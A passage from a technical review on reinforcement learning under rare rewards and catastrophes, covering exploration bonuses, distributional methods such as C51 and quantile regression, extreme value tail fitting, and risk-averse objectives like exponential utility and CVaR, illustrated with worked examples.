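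Chen and colleagues updated a model only on problems it had failed in all eight tries, with a reward of -1 for each wrong answer. On difficult benchmarks, the trained model was more likely than the original to solve a problem within 256 tries. If the algorithm does not subtract the group's average reward, eight failures still produce an update, which makes those answers less likely and leaves more probability for untried ones.

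Other results suggest that such discoveries are a small part of what training achieves. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared correct derivations by trained models with failed ones by their base models. A human checker confirmed ten apparently new steps in a random sample, but nine of them already appeared elsewhere in the base models' answers. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates web pages. None of 18 GRPO configurations clearly improved the agent on tasks it had largely mastered, but GRPO raised success by up to 22 points on tasks where the agent did better by sampling its actions than by always taking the most probable one.

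Sampling correct answers to a problem doesn't always teach the model to solve it reliably. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems on which the success rate is below 10% both before and after training, even though the model produced correct answers during training.

### Optimism when rewards have no upper limit

Optimism prevents an agent from giving up too early, but the size of the bonus has to match the size of the rewards. In Haupt and Narayanan's simulations with payoffs between -1 and 1, a ρ of 2 removed the aversion to risk and a ρ of 0.02 did not. If all payoffs were a thousand times larger, chance errors in the averages would be a thousand times larger too, and so would the bonus needed to cover them. For rewards between 0 and R, a standard choice is

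R·sqrt(2 log t / N)

Suppose an agent knows that one option always pays 100 and believes another could pay up to 10^9. If the second option pays nothing every time, its bonus falls below 100 only after about 7 × 10^15 tries. That is more than enough to find the jackpot in the jackpot gamble, which takes about a million tries. But the agent would try an option just as many times if it could never pay anything.

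At the railway crossing, where the range is two million and the true difference between the roads is ten minutes, the same bonus would make the car take the shortcut about two trillion times before settling on the highway. It would have more than 20 million collisions along the way. A bonus based on the measured variance of the returns would reduce the trips to tens of millions and the collisions to hundreds, which is still far too many outside a simulator.

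A more careful agent could put an upper bound on the probability of the large reward, R. After N misses in a row, it can be 99% confident that this probability is below about 4.6/N. The option's expected value from that reward is then at most about 4.6R/N, which falls below 100 after 46 million misses if R is 10^9. However, the number of misses needed grows in proportion to R. If the agent sets no upper limit on R, no number of misses will make it stop testing the option.

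The exploration bonus leaves the agent open to Pascalian offers, even if its value estimates do not. Yudkowsky's AI multiplies the stranger's promised or threatened outcome by a probability, which might fall fast enough as the outcome grows to make the offer worthless. The bonus isn't multiplied by a probability. It counts any possible reward at full size, and only failed tries reduce it. Bostrom's mugger offers 10^18 days of happy life for a wallet worth one day. Even the more careful agent would hand over 4.6 × 10^18 wallets before it stopped, and the mugger could keep it handing over wallets by raising the promise from time to time.

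A cap on rewards limits these tests, and so does a bound on the second moment (the average squared reward), even if single rewards can be any size. If the second moment is at most u, then after N tries, rewards the agent has not yet seen can add at most sqrt(4.6u/N) to the mean, at the same 99% confidence. With u at one million, the agent settles for the sure 100 after 460 misses, however large the promised reward. It would also give up on the jackpot gamble, which is the better choice but violates this bound.

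## Learning the whole distribution of returns

Even an agent that keeps trying an option usually stores only one number for it, the estimated average return. That average is the same for a sure 1,000 as for a one-in-a-million chance of 10^9 and otherwise nothing. Distributional reinforcement learning instead estimates the distribution of an option's returns, so the agent can represent a rare outcome separately from common ones.

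There are limits to how much this can help. The learned distribution describes chance in the environment and not the agent's doubts about the environment, as Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, emphasise. After 10,000 safe trips over the railway line, an accurate record of past returns contains no collisions. Most distributional agents also still choose the action with the highest average. (An agent can use the rest of the distribution if it has a different objective, such as CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes.)

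### C51 and its fixed range

The method that Bellemare and colleagues introduced, C51, represents every distribution by probabilities on 51 fixed values. For Atari games they spaced these values evenly from -10 to +10, which puts them 0.4 apart. After each step, the agent updates the probabilities for the state and action it has just left:

1. It looks up the probabilities for the best action in the next state.
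2. It converts each of the 51 values z into r + gz, the return that would result from the reward just received followed by z.
3. If r + gz lies beyond the end of the range, the agent moves its probability to the end value. Otherwise it splits the probability between the two nearest fixed values, giving more to the closer one.
4. It adjusts the network's output towards the resulting probabilities.

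For example, if r is 1, g is 0.99 and z is 2, the new return is 2.98. The agent gives 55% of that return's probability to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2, so their weighted average is 2.98. But if z is 10, the new return is 10.9, and all of its probability goes to 10.

C51 therefore counts a rare outcome at its full size if it falls within the range. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) shows that the splitting step preserves the average. It also proves that a table-based version of the algorithm finds the best policy if there is only one best policy and no return ever falls outside the range.

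C51 treats any return outside its range as if it were at the nearest end of the range. The jackpot gamble is worth 1,000 on average, but C51 with a maximum of 10 would value it at 0.00001. This limit is separate from reward clipping. C51 otherwise kept DQN's training setup, which clips each reward to at most 1, but the clipped rewards can still add up to a discounted return of 100.

A limited range of returns also understates catastrophes. Since ordinary trips home take well under 100 minutes, a designer might choose a range from -100 to 0. A collision would then count as a 100-minute trip and lower the shortcut's expected return by 0.00065 minutes instead of 20.

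A standard measure of accuracy barely registers this error. Rowland and colleagues use the Cramér distance, which is based on the squared difference between two cumulative distributions. They prove that the squared distance between the learned distribution and the true one is at most

(gap + 2q²d) / (1 - g)

The gap is the space between neighbouring values, q is the probability that a return falls outside the range, and d is how far beyond the range the returns extend. For the jackpot gamble, 2q²d is about 0.002, while the gap is 0.4. By this measure, the missing jackpot matters less than the spacing of the values, because the formula squares the jackpot's tiny probability.

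Widening the range causes a different problem. If the 51 values run from -10^9 to +10^9, they are 40 million apart. To represent a certain return of 100, the network must put a probability of 0.0000025 on 40 million and the rest on 0. As with DreamerV3, a tiny error in the probabilities can shift the estimate a long way.

*Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) studies this trade-off in a related method that spreads each estimated average over a row of bins but does not model the distribution of returns. The paper defines truncation bias as the difference between the average computed from the bins and the true average. A narrow range increases this bias, while a wide range makes the bins coarse.

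The algorithm learns the ends of the range of returns during training, penalising both the range's width and any probability left outside it. It performed as well as a fixed range on most simulated control tasks and better on several, especially those with humanoid robots. But the range can't expand to include an enormous reward before one occurs. Even then, the algorithm would probably not expand it far, because the penalty for probability outside the range depends on how much there is, not how far away it is.

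Some of C51's Atari results are relevant to rare rewards. Its median score over 57 games was 178% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN, and it did particularly well on Venture and Private Eye, where rewards are sparse. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that distributions are better at passing information about rare events back to earlier states, but they didn't test this explanation separately. Rewards in these games are also rare mainly because agents seldom find them, not because of chance.

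### Quantile regression and the 1-in-400 limit

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed C51's design. Their agent learns N values and gives each a fixed probability of 1/N, so it needs no preset range. Each value estimates a quantile, the point below which a given share of returns falls. The N values come closest to the true distribution, in the sense of having the smallest average distance from it, when value number i is the quantile at level

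(2i - 1) / 2N

These levels are the midpoints of N equal intervals between 0 and 1. With N = 200, the lowest level is 0.0025 and the highest is 0.9975.

If a gamble pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, a fraction 1 - p of its returns are 0, so every quantile at a level below 1 - p is 0 and every quantile at a higher level is R. If p is less than 1/400, then 1 - p is above 0.9975, and all 200 quantiles are 0. The agent's value estimate is the average of these quantiles, so it is also 0, however large R is and however long the agent trains.

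The agent in effect rounds the probability of the prize to the nearest multiple of 1/200:

| True probability of R | Estimates equal to R | Weight of R in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 300 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

So an agent with 200 quantiles overvalues the 1-in-300 prize by half and ignores the 1-in-500 prize. It also ignores the train. If ordinary trips on the shortcut take 35 minutes, all 200 estimates settle at -35, and the car prefers the shortcut to the highway, at -45, even after a billion trips and 10,000 collisions. (If ordinary returns vary, the rare outcome slightly shifts which of them the quantiles pick out, but its size still makes no difference.)

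The rounding happens again at every step of a longer task. Suppose the jackpot is behind three doors, each of which opens on one try in 100. At the third door, two of the 200 estimates equal the jackpot, which is exactly right. At the second door, the chance of reaching the jackpot is one in 10,000, so all the estimates are 0, and the agent at the first door learns nothing about the jackpot. Ordinary TD would multiply the probabilities and keep the jackpot in its average.

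Many agents also use a smoothed version of the quantile loss, which penalises errors smaller than a threshold κ in proportion to their square. With κ = 1, the highest of the 200 estimates for the one-in-a-million jackpot settles at about 0.0004 instead of 0, again regardless of the jackpot's size. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this smoothing can make the whole learned distribution collapse towards its mean and lose its tails.

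More quantiles would help in principle. Including an outcome with probability p takes more than 1/(2p) quantiles, which means more than 50,000 for the collision and more than 500,000 for the jackpot. But *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that accuracy also depends on the number of samples. Adding quantiles makes the network's output larger but provides no new samples.

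### Quantile learning with infinite variance

Despite this blind spot, quantile methods can estimate averages better than ordinary TD when rewards are very noisy. Quantile TD changes each estimate θ_i by

θ_i := θ_i + a(τ_i - F_i)

Here τ_i is the quantile level that θ_i estimates. To find F_i, the agent discounts each of the next state's quantile estimates, adds the reward, and takes the share of the results that fall below θ_i. The update depends only on whether each result is above or below θ_i, not on how far away it is, so no update can exceed the step size a.

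In *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023) compared this rule with ordinary TD in small environments, using 128 quantiles and a table instead of a network. They tried a range of step sizes for each method and repeated every run 1,000 times. When rewards came from a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance, quantile TD had a substantially lower squared error for all three patterns of movement between states they tested. It also did better than ordinary TD when the noise was milder, including in environments where only the next state was random. In a fully deterministic environment, ordinary TD was far more accurate.

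Bounded updates explain much of this pattern. In ordinary TD, an extreme reward causes an extreme update, so the agent needs a small step size to average out the noise. Quantile TD can use larger steps because its updates are bounded. When there is no noise, however, large errors are informative, and quantile TD can't correct them any faster than small ones. A variant that had bounded updates but learned only the randomness of a single step was generally less accurate than quantile TD, so bounded updates are not the whole explanation.

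The same bound makes quantile TD insensitive to the size of a jackpot. With a step size of 0.01, a jackpot of 10^9 raises the highest of 200 quantile estimates by only 0.009975, the same as a jackpot of 1,000 would. It raises an ordinary TD estimate by 10^7. Each miss then lowers the quantile estimate by 0.000025, so about 400 misses undo this increase, and the next jackpot is about a million draws away.

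The infinite-variance experiment didn't expose this weakness because a t-distribution is symmetric, so the errors from missing the extremes on each side cancel. Even for a lopsided distribution, the mean can be only modestly underestimated if the tail is smooth. The reward that exceeds any x above 1 with probability x^-1.5 has a true mean of 3, and 200 exact quantiles average about 2.75. An isolated jackpot's contribution to the mean is lost entirely, because there are no moderately large rewards leading up to it.

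Rowland and colleagues prove that if all rewards lie within a range of width W, the error that remains after unlimited training is at most

W / (2N(1 - g)²)

The jackpot gamble ends after one draw, so g can be set to 0. With 200 quantiles, the bound is then 2.5 million, which easily allows an error of 1,000. The error must stay below 900 for the gamble to be valued above a sure 100, and guaranteeing that would take about 556,000 quantiles. In their experiments, 16 quantiles did about as well as 128, and they say that tens are generally enough in practice. That advice suits environments like theirs, but 16 quantiles can miss anything rarer than one in 32.

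### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme quantiles are also hard to estimate from data. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the variance of a quantile estimate is inversely proportional to the square of the probability density at that quantile, and the density is low in the tails. For the smooth heavy-tailed reward above, 10,000 draws give the median to within about 0.7%, but the 0.9975 quantile only to within about 13%.

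Extreme value theory, which insurers and hydrologists use to estimate the size of disasters larger than any on record, addresses this by learning the shape of the tail from moderately extreme outcomes. Its central result here is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a threshold follow, more and more closely as the threshold rises, a generalised Pareto distribution:

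P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(-1/ξ)

The scale σ stretches the curve and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes an exponential, and if ξ is negative, outcomes have an upper limit.

Suppose the car has made 10,000 safe trips on the shortcut. Extrapolation then works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold, say 50 minutes, which 500 of the trips exceeded.
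2. Calculate the excesses. Suppose they have a mean m of 10 minutes and a variance s² of 200.
3. Fit the curve. Matching the mean and variance gives ξ = (s² - m²)/(2s²) = 0.25 and σ = m(1 - ξ) = 7.5.
4. Read off rarer outcomes. One trip in 100,000 should exceed the threshold by 222 minutes or more, and so take at least 272 minutes.

The longest trip in the data probably took about three hours, so the curve extrapolates to delays longer than any in the data. The extrapolation depends heavily on ξ. With the same mean excess, the one-in-100,000 trip would take 135 minutes if ξ were 0 and almost 750 minutes if it were 0.5. With 25 excesses instead of 500, the estimate of ξ would typically be off by 0.25. Raising the threshold leaves fewer excesses, while lowering it includes ordinary outcomes that may not follow the curve.

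*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) uses this method to train policies that minimise the average cost of the worst outcomes. One experiment targeted the worst 0.2% of costs with 2,000 simulated runs per update, so a plain average of the worst outcomes used only four runs. The tail fit found the best policy faster than the plain average did, and its advantage grew as the tail became heavier. The costs were drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution, so the fit's main assumption held exactly.

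In their other, more realistic experiment, a bank had sold a stock option and traded every week for 26 weeks to limit its losses. The policy was a single number, the fraction of one type of risk to remove, and the target was the worst 0.1% of losses. A brute-force search with a million simulations for each of several fractions found that the best was about 0.60. With 1,000 simulations per update, when the worst 0.1% is a single run, the tail fit came much closer to 0.60 than the plain method did. Its advantage was smaller with 10,000, and neither method reached the exact optimum.

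The algorithm had to re-estimate the tail once for every policy parameter, which is impractical for a neural network. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) computes the whole gradient at once instead. In a similar hedging problem, networks trained with the tail fit behaved much like those trained without it in normal markets and lost less in extreme ones.

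Somavaji and colleagues added a Pareto tail to a quantile-based agent. In one test, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah had a 5% chance of receiving a penalty of 50 at each step when it ran faster than a set speed. The trained agents broke the limit on 2.9% of steps, compared with 17% to 41% for three other risk-averse methods, and earned about as much reward as the best of them. With two other robots they were again the safest, but earned less. These penalties were not very rare, since an agent that always ran too fast would have received about 5,000 of them during training.

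*EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) found smaller gains in option hedging. In a volatile market, its agent lost more than 12.66 in only 1% of tests, compared with 14.47 for an agent without the Pareto tail. In calmer markets, the agents with and without the tail performed similarly. This method and that of Somavaji and colleagues both fit the tail to the agent's learned quantiles rather than to raw returns, so an outcome missing from the quantiles doesn't affect the fit.

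Most of these methods also restrict ξ. When ξ is 1 or more, the fitted tail has an infinite mean, as in the St. Petersburg game, and a few large losses could make the estimate infinite. Davar and colleagues therefore reject any fit with ξ above 0.9. Matching the mean and variance, as in the example, always gives a ξ below 0.5. These limits rule out a Pascalian tail regardless of the data, as do the moment bounds behind truncated means.

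### Rare events with a different cause

The fit assumes that the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, that the threshold is high enough for the Pareto curve to apply, and that the same process produces both the moderately extreme outcomes and the most extreme ones. The last assumption is plausible for market losses, since a crash is a larger version of a bad week. It is not plausible for driving if the moderately extreme outcomes are traffic delays and the most extreme are collisions, because these are different kinds of events.

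The curve fitted to the 10,000 safe trips gives a chance of about 2.5 × 10^-21 for a loss of two million, but the true chance is 10^-5. More safe trips would make the curve more accurate for delays but not for trains. A goodness-of-fit test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the curve fits every trip in the sample. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that passing such a test does not show that the tail is Pareto.

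The theorem doesn't cover this case either. It requires large outcomes to thin out gradually, and a single fixed penalty far beyond all the other outcomes breaks that condition. If the penalty varied from one collision to another, the theorem might apply, but only above a threshold so high that only collisions exceeded it, and safe trips provide no data there. The jackpot gamble is even less suitable, because every return is 0 until the first jackpot, which leaves nothing to fit.

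Including a single collision in the sample would not fix the fit either. If one of the 500 excesses were two million minutes, matching the mean and variance would give a ξ of almost 0.5 and a σ of about 2,000. With these values, the curve would imply that half of all late trips exceed the threshold by more than 1,600 minutes. A goodness-of-fit test would reject this curve, and the methods of Davar and colleagues and of Pérez Mendoza and Godin would then use the plain average of the worst observed outcomes instead.

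Extrapolation could work at the crossing if the car recorded how close it came to a collision, such as the number of seconds between its crossing and the next train. Gaps of ten, five and two seconds would then be evidence about gaps of zero. But the car's program can't detect trains, so it can't distinguish a near miss from an empty line.

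## Objectives that weight one tail more than the other

An agent that has learned the full distribution of its returns still needs a rule for comparing distributions, and standard agents compare their averages. A designer can instead choose an objective that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or to the best ones. Weighting the worst outcomes might make an agent careful about catastrophes without also making it pursue rare, enormous rewards. But the agent still learns from sampled returns, so no objective can give weight to an outcome that is missing from the sample.

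### When the average describes almost no one

In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use a coin-toss game to argue that the expected return can be the wrong target. An agent starts with a wealth of 100 and decides how much to stake on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake, and tails takes away 40%. On average the agent gains 5% of its stake, so it maximises its expected wealth by staking all its wealth on every toss.

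After 100 rounds of this, the mean wealth is 100 × 1.05^100, or about 13,150. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the median is 100 × 0.9^50, or about 0.5. Only 14% of agents end up with more than they started with. Half of the mean comes from runs with at least 72 wins, which occur about once in 160,000 runs.

An agent that trains on a few thousand games can still learn to stake too much, even though it will probably never see a long winning streak. Baumann and colleagues report that PPO learned policies that were less ruinous than staking everything but still lost money. The likely reason is that the agent is as likely to win 50% as to lose 40% on any single toss, so an algorithm that adds up gains toss by toss can overvalue large stakes from ordinary tosses alone.

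A reward process is ergodic if the average over many agents equals the long-run average for a single agent. The coin-toss game is not ergodic, so the right average depends on the purpose. An investor who spread money over millions of independent agents could expect to end up near the mean, while the owner of a single agent should expect to lose almost everything.

Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected return per trip, about 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it will eventually be destroyed. This example is less of a problem for expected returns than the coin-toss game, because the designer can count the return over the robot's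 whole life. From 23 trips onwards, the safe route has the higher expected total. In the coin-toss game, a longer horizon widens the gap between the mean and the median.

For a single agent that plays for a long time, the average logarithm of its growth matters more than the average gain. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth, this is

(1/2)·ln(1 + 0.5f) + (1/2)·ln(1 - 0.4f)

It is highest when f is 1/4, which gives a median of about 186 after 100 rounds. With f above 1/2, the typical agent loses money. Baumann and colleagues review three ways for an agent to learn such a policy without knowing the rules of the game:

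- **Transforming the return.** The algorithm uses a recorded run to find out how the size of the rewards depends on the return so far. From this it constructs a function h, and the agent then learns from changes in h instead of changes in wealth.
- **Adding the growth rate to the objective.** The agent maximises a mixture of the expected return and its own growth rate, which it estimates from the geometric mean of recent results.
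- **Repeating the decision.** The agent faces the same choice many times within one training run and learns from where the whole sequence leads.

Agents trained with each of these methods did better in the coin-toss game than agents trained the standard way, but researchers have tried the methods only in fairly simple environments. The transformation requires a recorded sequence of returns, and the growth-rate method works only with a discrete set of actions.

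An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth gives little weight to jackpots. It would give up only about 0.002% of its wealth for a one-in-a-million chance of multiplying it by a billion. But the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so the agent would give up 99% of its wealth to avoid any chance of losing everything.

### Exponential utility

Exponential utility has a similar asymmetry, and the designer can choose its direction. The agent maximises

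(1/b)·ln E[exp(bR)]

where R is the return. The result is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that the agent considers exactly as good as the gamble. As b approaches zero, it approaches the expected return. For small values of b, it is roughly the mean plus b/2 times the variance, so a negative b makes the agent avoid risk and a positive b makes it seek risk. As b goes to plus or minus infinity, the objective approaches the best or the worst possible return.

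*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with b = -0.01 per dollar. For a gamble with equal chances of 100 dollars and nothing, the average of exp(-0.01R) is 0.684, and -100·ln(0.684) is about 38. The agent would therefore take the gamble over a sure 37 dollars but not over a sure 39.

At very small probabilities, the two directions give very different results. In the table, each outcome has a probability of 10^-9 and the alternative is a return of 0:

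| Outcome | Expected return | b = -0.1 | b = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1,000 | 10^-6 | 10^-8 | 793 |
| Gain of 10^9 | 1 | 10^-8 | almost 10^9 |
| Loss of 100 | -10^-7 | -0.0002 | -10^-8 |
| Loss of 1,000 | -10^-6 | -793 | -10^-8 |

With b = -0.1, exp(bR) approaches zero as the gain grows. Even an infinite gain could only remove a billionth of the average, so no promise at these odds is worth more than 10^-8. A loss of 1,000, by contrast, turns exp(bR) into e^100, or about 10^43, which swamps the small probability. If a loss L with probability p is large enough, its certainty equivalent is about

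-(L - ln(1/p)/|b|)

If the threat has a probability of one in a billion, the amount subtracted from L is 207. Making the threat a million times less probable raises this amount by only 138.

Such an agent would keep its wallet when Bostrom's mugger promises extra days of life, but it would pay Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens to kill people. An agent that maximises expected return can ignore ever larger threats if their probability falls faster than their size grows. With exponential utility, the probability would have to fall exponentially with the size of the loss, but under Solomonoff induction it can fall far more slowly. With a positive b, the agent instead ignores threats and pays for promises.

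The size of b also has to suit the task. Suppose the car evaluates its trips home using b = -5 × 10^-7 per minute. The one-in-100,000 chance of a collision then counts as about 34 minutes, compared with 20 in the expected return. If b were twenty times as large in magnitude, the same chance would count as about 850,000 minutes, and the car would accept a detour of more than a year and a half to avoid the railway line.

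All these figures assume that the agent knows the probabilities. If it estimates the average of exp(bR) from 10,000 sampled runs, a one-in-a-billion loss will almost certainly not appear in the sample, so it won't affect the estimate. If the loss of 1,000 occurs once, the estimated objective with b = -0.1 jumps from 0 to about -908. A risk-averse agent that learns only from its own returns therefore misses most rare threats, just as other agents that learn this way do. The agent at risk of paying is one that plans with a model or accepts a stated probability.

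### Conditional value at risk

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, puts a limit on this extra weight. At level alpha, it is the average return over the worst fraction alpha of runs:

CVaR_alpha(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_alpha]

Here q_alpha is the alpha-quantile of the returns. (If many runs tie at this value, only enough of them count to make up the fraction.)

Suppose a catastrophe lowers the return by L with probability p, where p is less than alpha. It makes up a share p/alpha of the tail, so it contributes -pL/alpha to CVaR, which is 1/alpha times its contribution to the expected return. With alpha at 1%, the risk of a collision on the shortcut counts as 2,000 minutes instead of 20. If every safe trip on the shortcut takes 35 minutes, its CVaR is -2,035, compared with -45 for the highway. A jackpot contributes nothing, because ordinary returns fill the worst 1%.

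CVaR is thus unaffected by promises at tiny probabilities, and it exaggerates threats much less than exponential utility does. With alpha at 5%, a one-in-a-billion loss of 1,000 counts as -0.00002 under CVaR and -793 under exponential utility. Yudkowsky's mugger would still succeed against an agent that computed CVaR from stated probabilities, because the threat already dominates the expected return and CVaR multiplies it by 20.

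The standard way to train for CVaR is a policy gradient, which works as follows:

1. The agent collects N runs with its current policy.
2. It keeps the fraction alpha with the lowest returns and discards the rest.
3. It sets q to the highest return among those it kept.
4. It makes the actions in each remaining run less likely, in proportion to how far that run's return fell below q.

As a formula, the gradient estimate is

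(1/(alpha·N)) · Σ (R_i - q)·∇log π(actions in run i)

where the sum covers only the runs kept in step 2.

With N = 400 and alpha at 5%, the car learns from the 20 worst trips in each batch. Even if it always takes the shortcut, only about one batch in 250 contains a collision. In that batch, the collision counts 20 times as much as in an ordinary policy gradient, because the algorithm divides by 20 trips instead of 400. The other 249 batches have no collisions, so their worst trips are just the slow ones. If the car uses both roads and traffic varies about equally on each, most of its slowest trips will be on the highway. A car trained to be risk-averse will then learn to take the shortcut across the railway until a batch includes a collision.

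Learning CVaR by TD causes further difficulties. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes CVaR for the total return from a version that the agent recomputes at every step, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a catastrophe happens only after three events in a row, each with a probability of 1%. With alpha at 5%, CVaR for the total return gives the catastrophe 20 times the weight that the expected return does. Recomputing CVaR at each step multiplies the weight by 20 three times, which makes it 8,000 times as large.

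Estimation errors also grow as the tail gets smaller. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (Wu, Lei and Huang, 2026) studies an algorithm that estimates a tail threshold y and uses it to compute the learning target. For the worst 20% of outcomes, a loss x above the threshold gives a target of 5x - 4y, which multiplies any error in y by four. For the worst 1%, the target is 100x - 99y, which multiplies the error by 99. The paper's version of the algorithm adapts its step sizes and decides how to allocate its samples, and this reduced a measure of error in the values by about 85%.

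Wu and colleagues tested the resulting policy on daily Bitcoin trading. On later data, it earned 23.6% with 9.6% volatility, while holding Bitcoin earned 35.4% with 47.9% volatility. Risk-averse objectives typically give up some average return in exchange for smaller losses. Bitcoin has bad days often enough for an agent to learn from them.

### Blindness to success

A CVaR policy gradient can fail even when the sample contains everything the agent needs. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this problem "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a small environment, the Guarded Maze.

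The agent starts at a random place in the lower half of the maze and earns 16 points for reaching a target. It loses one point per step, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of runs. The guard takes points from the agent, in an amount that varies from run to run and averages 32. A longer path avoids the zone. The agent can see where it is but not whether there is a guard.

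The guard takes away 6.4 points per crossing on average, and the short path has the higher expected return. In the worst 5% of crossings, however, the loss averages about 76 points, so the long path has a much better CVaR at that level.

Early in training, most runs reach neither the target nor the guard, and these all return -32. When Greenberg and colleagues trained an agent with the standard CVaR policy gradient, it took the long path in up to half of the runs in a batch. These runs scored too well to be among the worst 5%, so the algorithm discarded them. In most batches, the worst 5% all returned exactly -32, so q was also -32. R_i - q was therefore zero for each of them, and the policy did not change.

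Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a beta-tail barrier if its worst fraction beta of returns are all the same. In the maze, beta was as high as 90%. If beta is larger than alpha, the algorithm can learn only from a batch that happens to contain unusually few of these identical returns. They prove that the probability of getting such a batch within n updates is at most

n·e^(-2N(beta - alpha)²)

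With 400 runs per update, alpha at 5% and beta at 25%, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below 10^-7. A batch would normally contain about 100 of the identical returns, and escaping requires fewer than about 20. Until that happens, the policy stays the same, so the next batch is no more likely to succeed.

Larger batches make the problem worse. They match the true proportions more closely, so the identical returns are even more likely to fill the worst 5%, and the bound shrinks exponentially with N. Starting from a policy trained on the expected return doesn't help in the maze either, because that policy already prefers the short path.

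A CVaR policy gradient can discard a solution that appears in its sample, and, like an ordinary learner, it can miss a catastrophe that never does. If an agent's ordinary failures all have the same return, the algorithm may learn nothing from them, from its successes, or from a catastrophe that has yet to happen.

### CeSoR

Greenberg and colleagues' solution, CeSoR (short for cross-entropy soft-risk), separates the choice of conditions from the choice of runs to learn from. It tries to find difficult conditions while still learning from the runs that handled them well. In each round of training it does the following:

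1. It draws 20% of the environment's conditions from their normal distribution and 80% from an adjusted one. In the maze, the conditions are the presence of the guard and the size of the payment.
2. It lets the agent act under these conditions and gives each run a weight to correct for the adjusted probabilities.
3. It shifts the adjusted distribution towards the conditions that led to the worst returns.
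4. It updates the policy from the worst fraction alpha' of runs. This fraction starts at 1, so that at first every run counts, and falls steadily until it reaches alpha after 80% of training.

CeSoR learned the long path in the Guarded Maze, but it needed both the sampler and the gradual change in alpha' to do so. With the sampler alone, the agent still ignored its successes. When alpha' changed gradually but the sampler was removed, the agent took its successes into account but learned the short path, because for much of training it was close to maximising the expected return.

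In another test, a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leading car made 20 decisions per run, each with a 0.2% probability of hard braking. With alpha at 1%, CeSoR's average penalty in the worst runs was 28% lower than that of the other methods, and it avoided the rare accidents that occurred with a policy trained on the expected return. The standard CVaR method performed worse than the ordinary policy gradient even on CVaR, which it was meant to optimise.

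In a third environment, the agent decided how many servers to run for a website with occasional surges of visitors. CeSoR normally kept five servers and added more when a surge came. The standard CVaR method kept eight at all times, while the ordinary policy gradient kept four and was slower to serve visitors during surges.

These dangers were uncommon but not extremely rare. The guard was present in one run in five, and the leading car braked hard in about 4% of runs, so a normal batch of 400 would contain around 16 examples of hard braking. CeSoR can in principle make much rarer dangers common, but the designer has to know which conditions to vary and be able to control them. CeSoR also limits its correction weights to between 1/5 and 5 for stability. If it raised the chance of a collision from one in 100,000 to one in ten, the correct weight would be 0.0001, but the limit would raise it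 to 0.2. The car would then train as if collisions were about 2,000 times more frequent than they are.

### Learning from the runs that CVaR discards

Later methods are designed to avoid blindness to success without controlling the environment. Luo and colleagues observed that an agent often needs to be cautious only in some states. Their policy mixes an ordinary policy with an adjustable one, in proportions learned for each state. The ordinary part learns from every run and leads the agent to some successes, so the worst returns are no longer all the same. In a version of the maze, the agent relied on the adjustable part mainly near the start, where it had to choose between the two paths.

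*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a quantile-based gradient to the usual CVaR gradient and can phase it out later in training. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below alpha, and an agent can learn quantiles step by step from every transition, including those in successful runs. The method optimises a range of quantiles because optimising a single one would ignore all outcomes worse than that quantile.

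Luo and Delage compared their method with several earlier ones, averaging ten training runs for each. In a maze where one square on the short path gave a very noisy reward, the standard CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return Capping, which lowers any return above a target quantile to that quantile, earned high returns but learned to take the long path in only some of its training runs. Luo and Delage's method learned to take the long path quickly and reliably.

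One experiment used a version of LunarLander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land safely, with a large random reward added for landing on the right-hand side. Only the proposed method came close to landing on the left every time. It also did well at balancing a pendulum while avoiding a region with noisy rewards.

In all three tasks the agent encounters the noise whenever it enters the risky area, so the results show that an agent can learn to avoid risks it encounters often. For very rare risks, the quantile part has the same limitation as distributional agents. With 200 quantiles, an outcome rarer than one in 400 doesn't affect any of them.

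### Risk-sensitive language models

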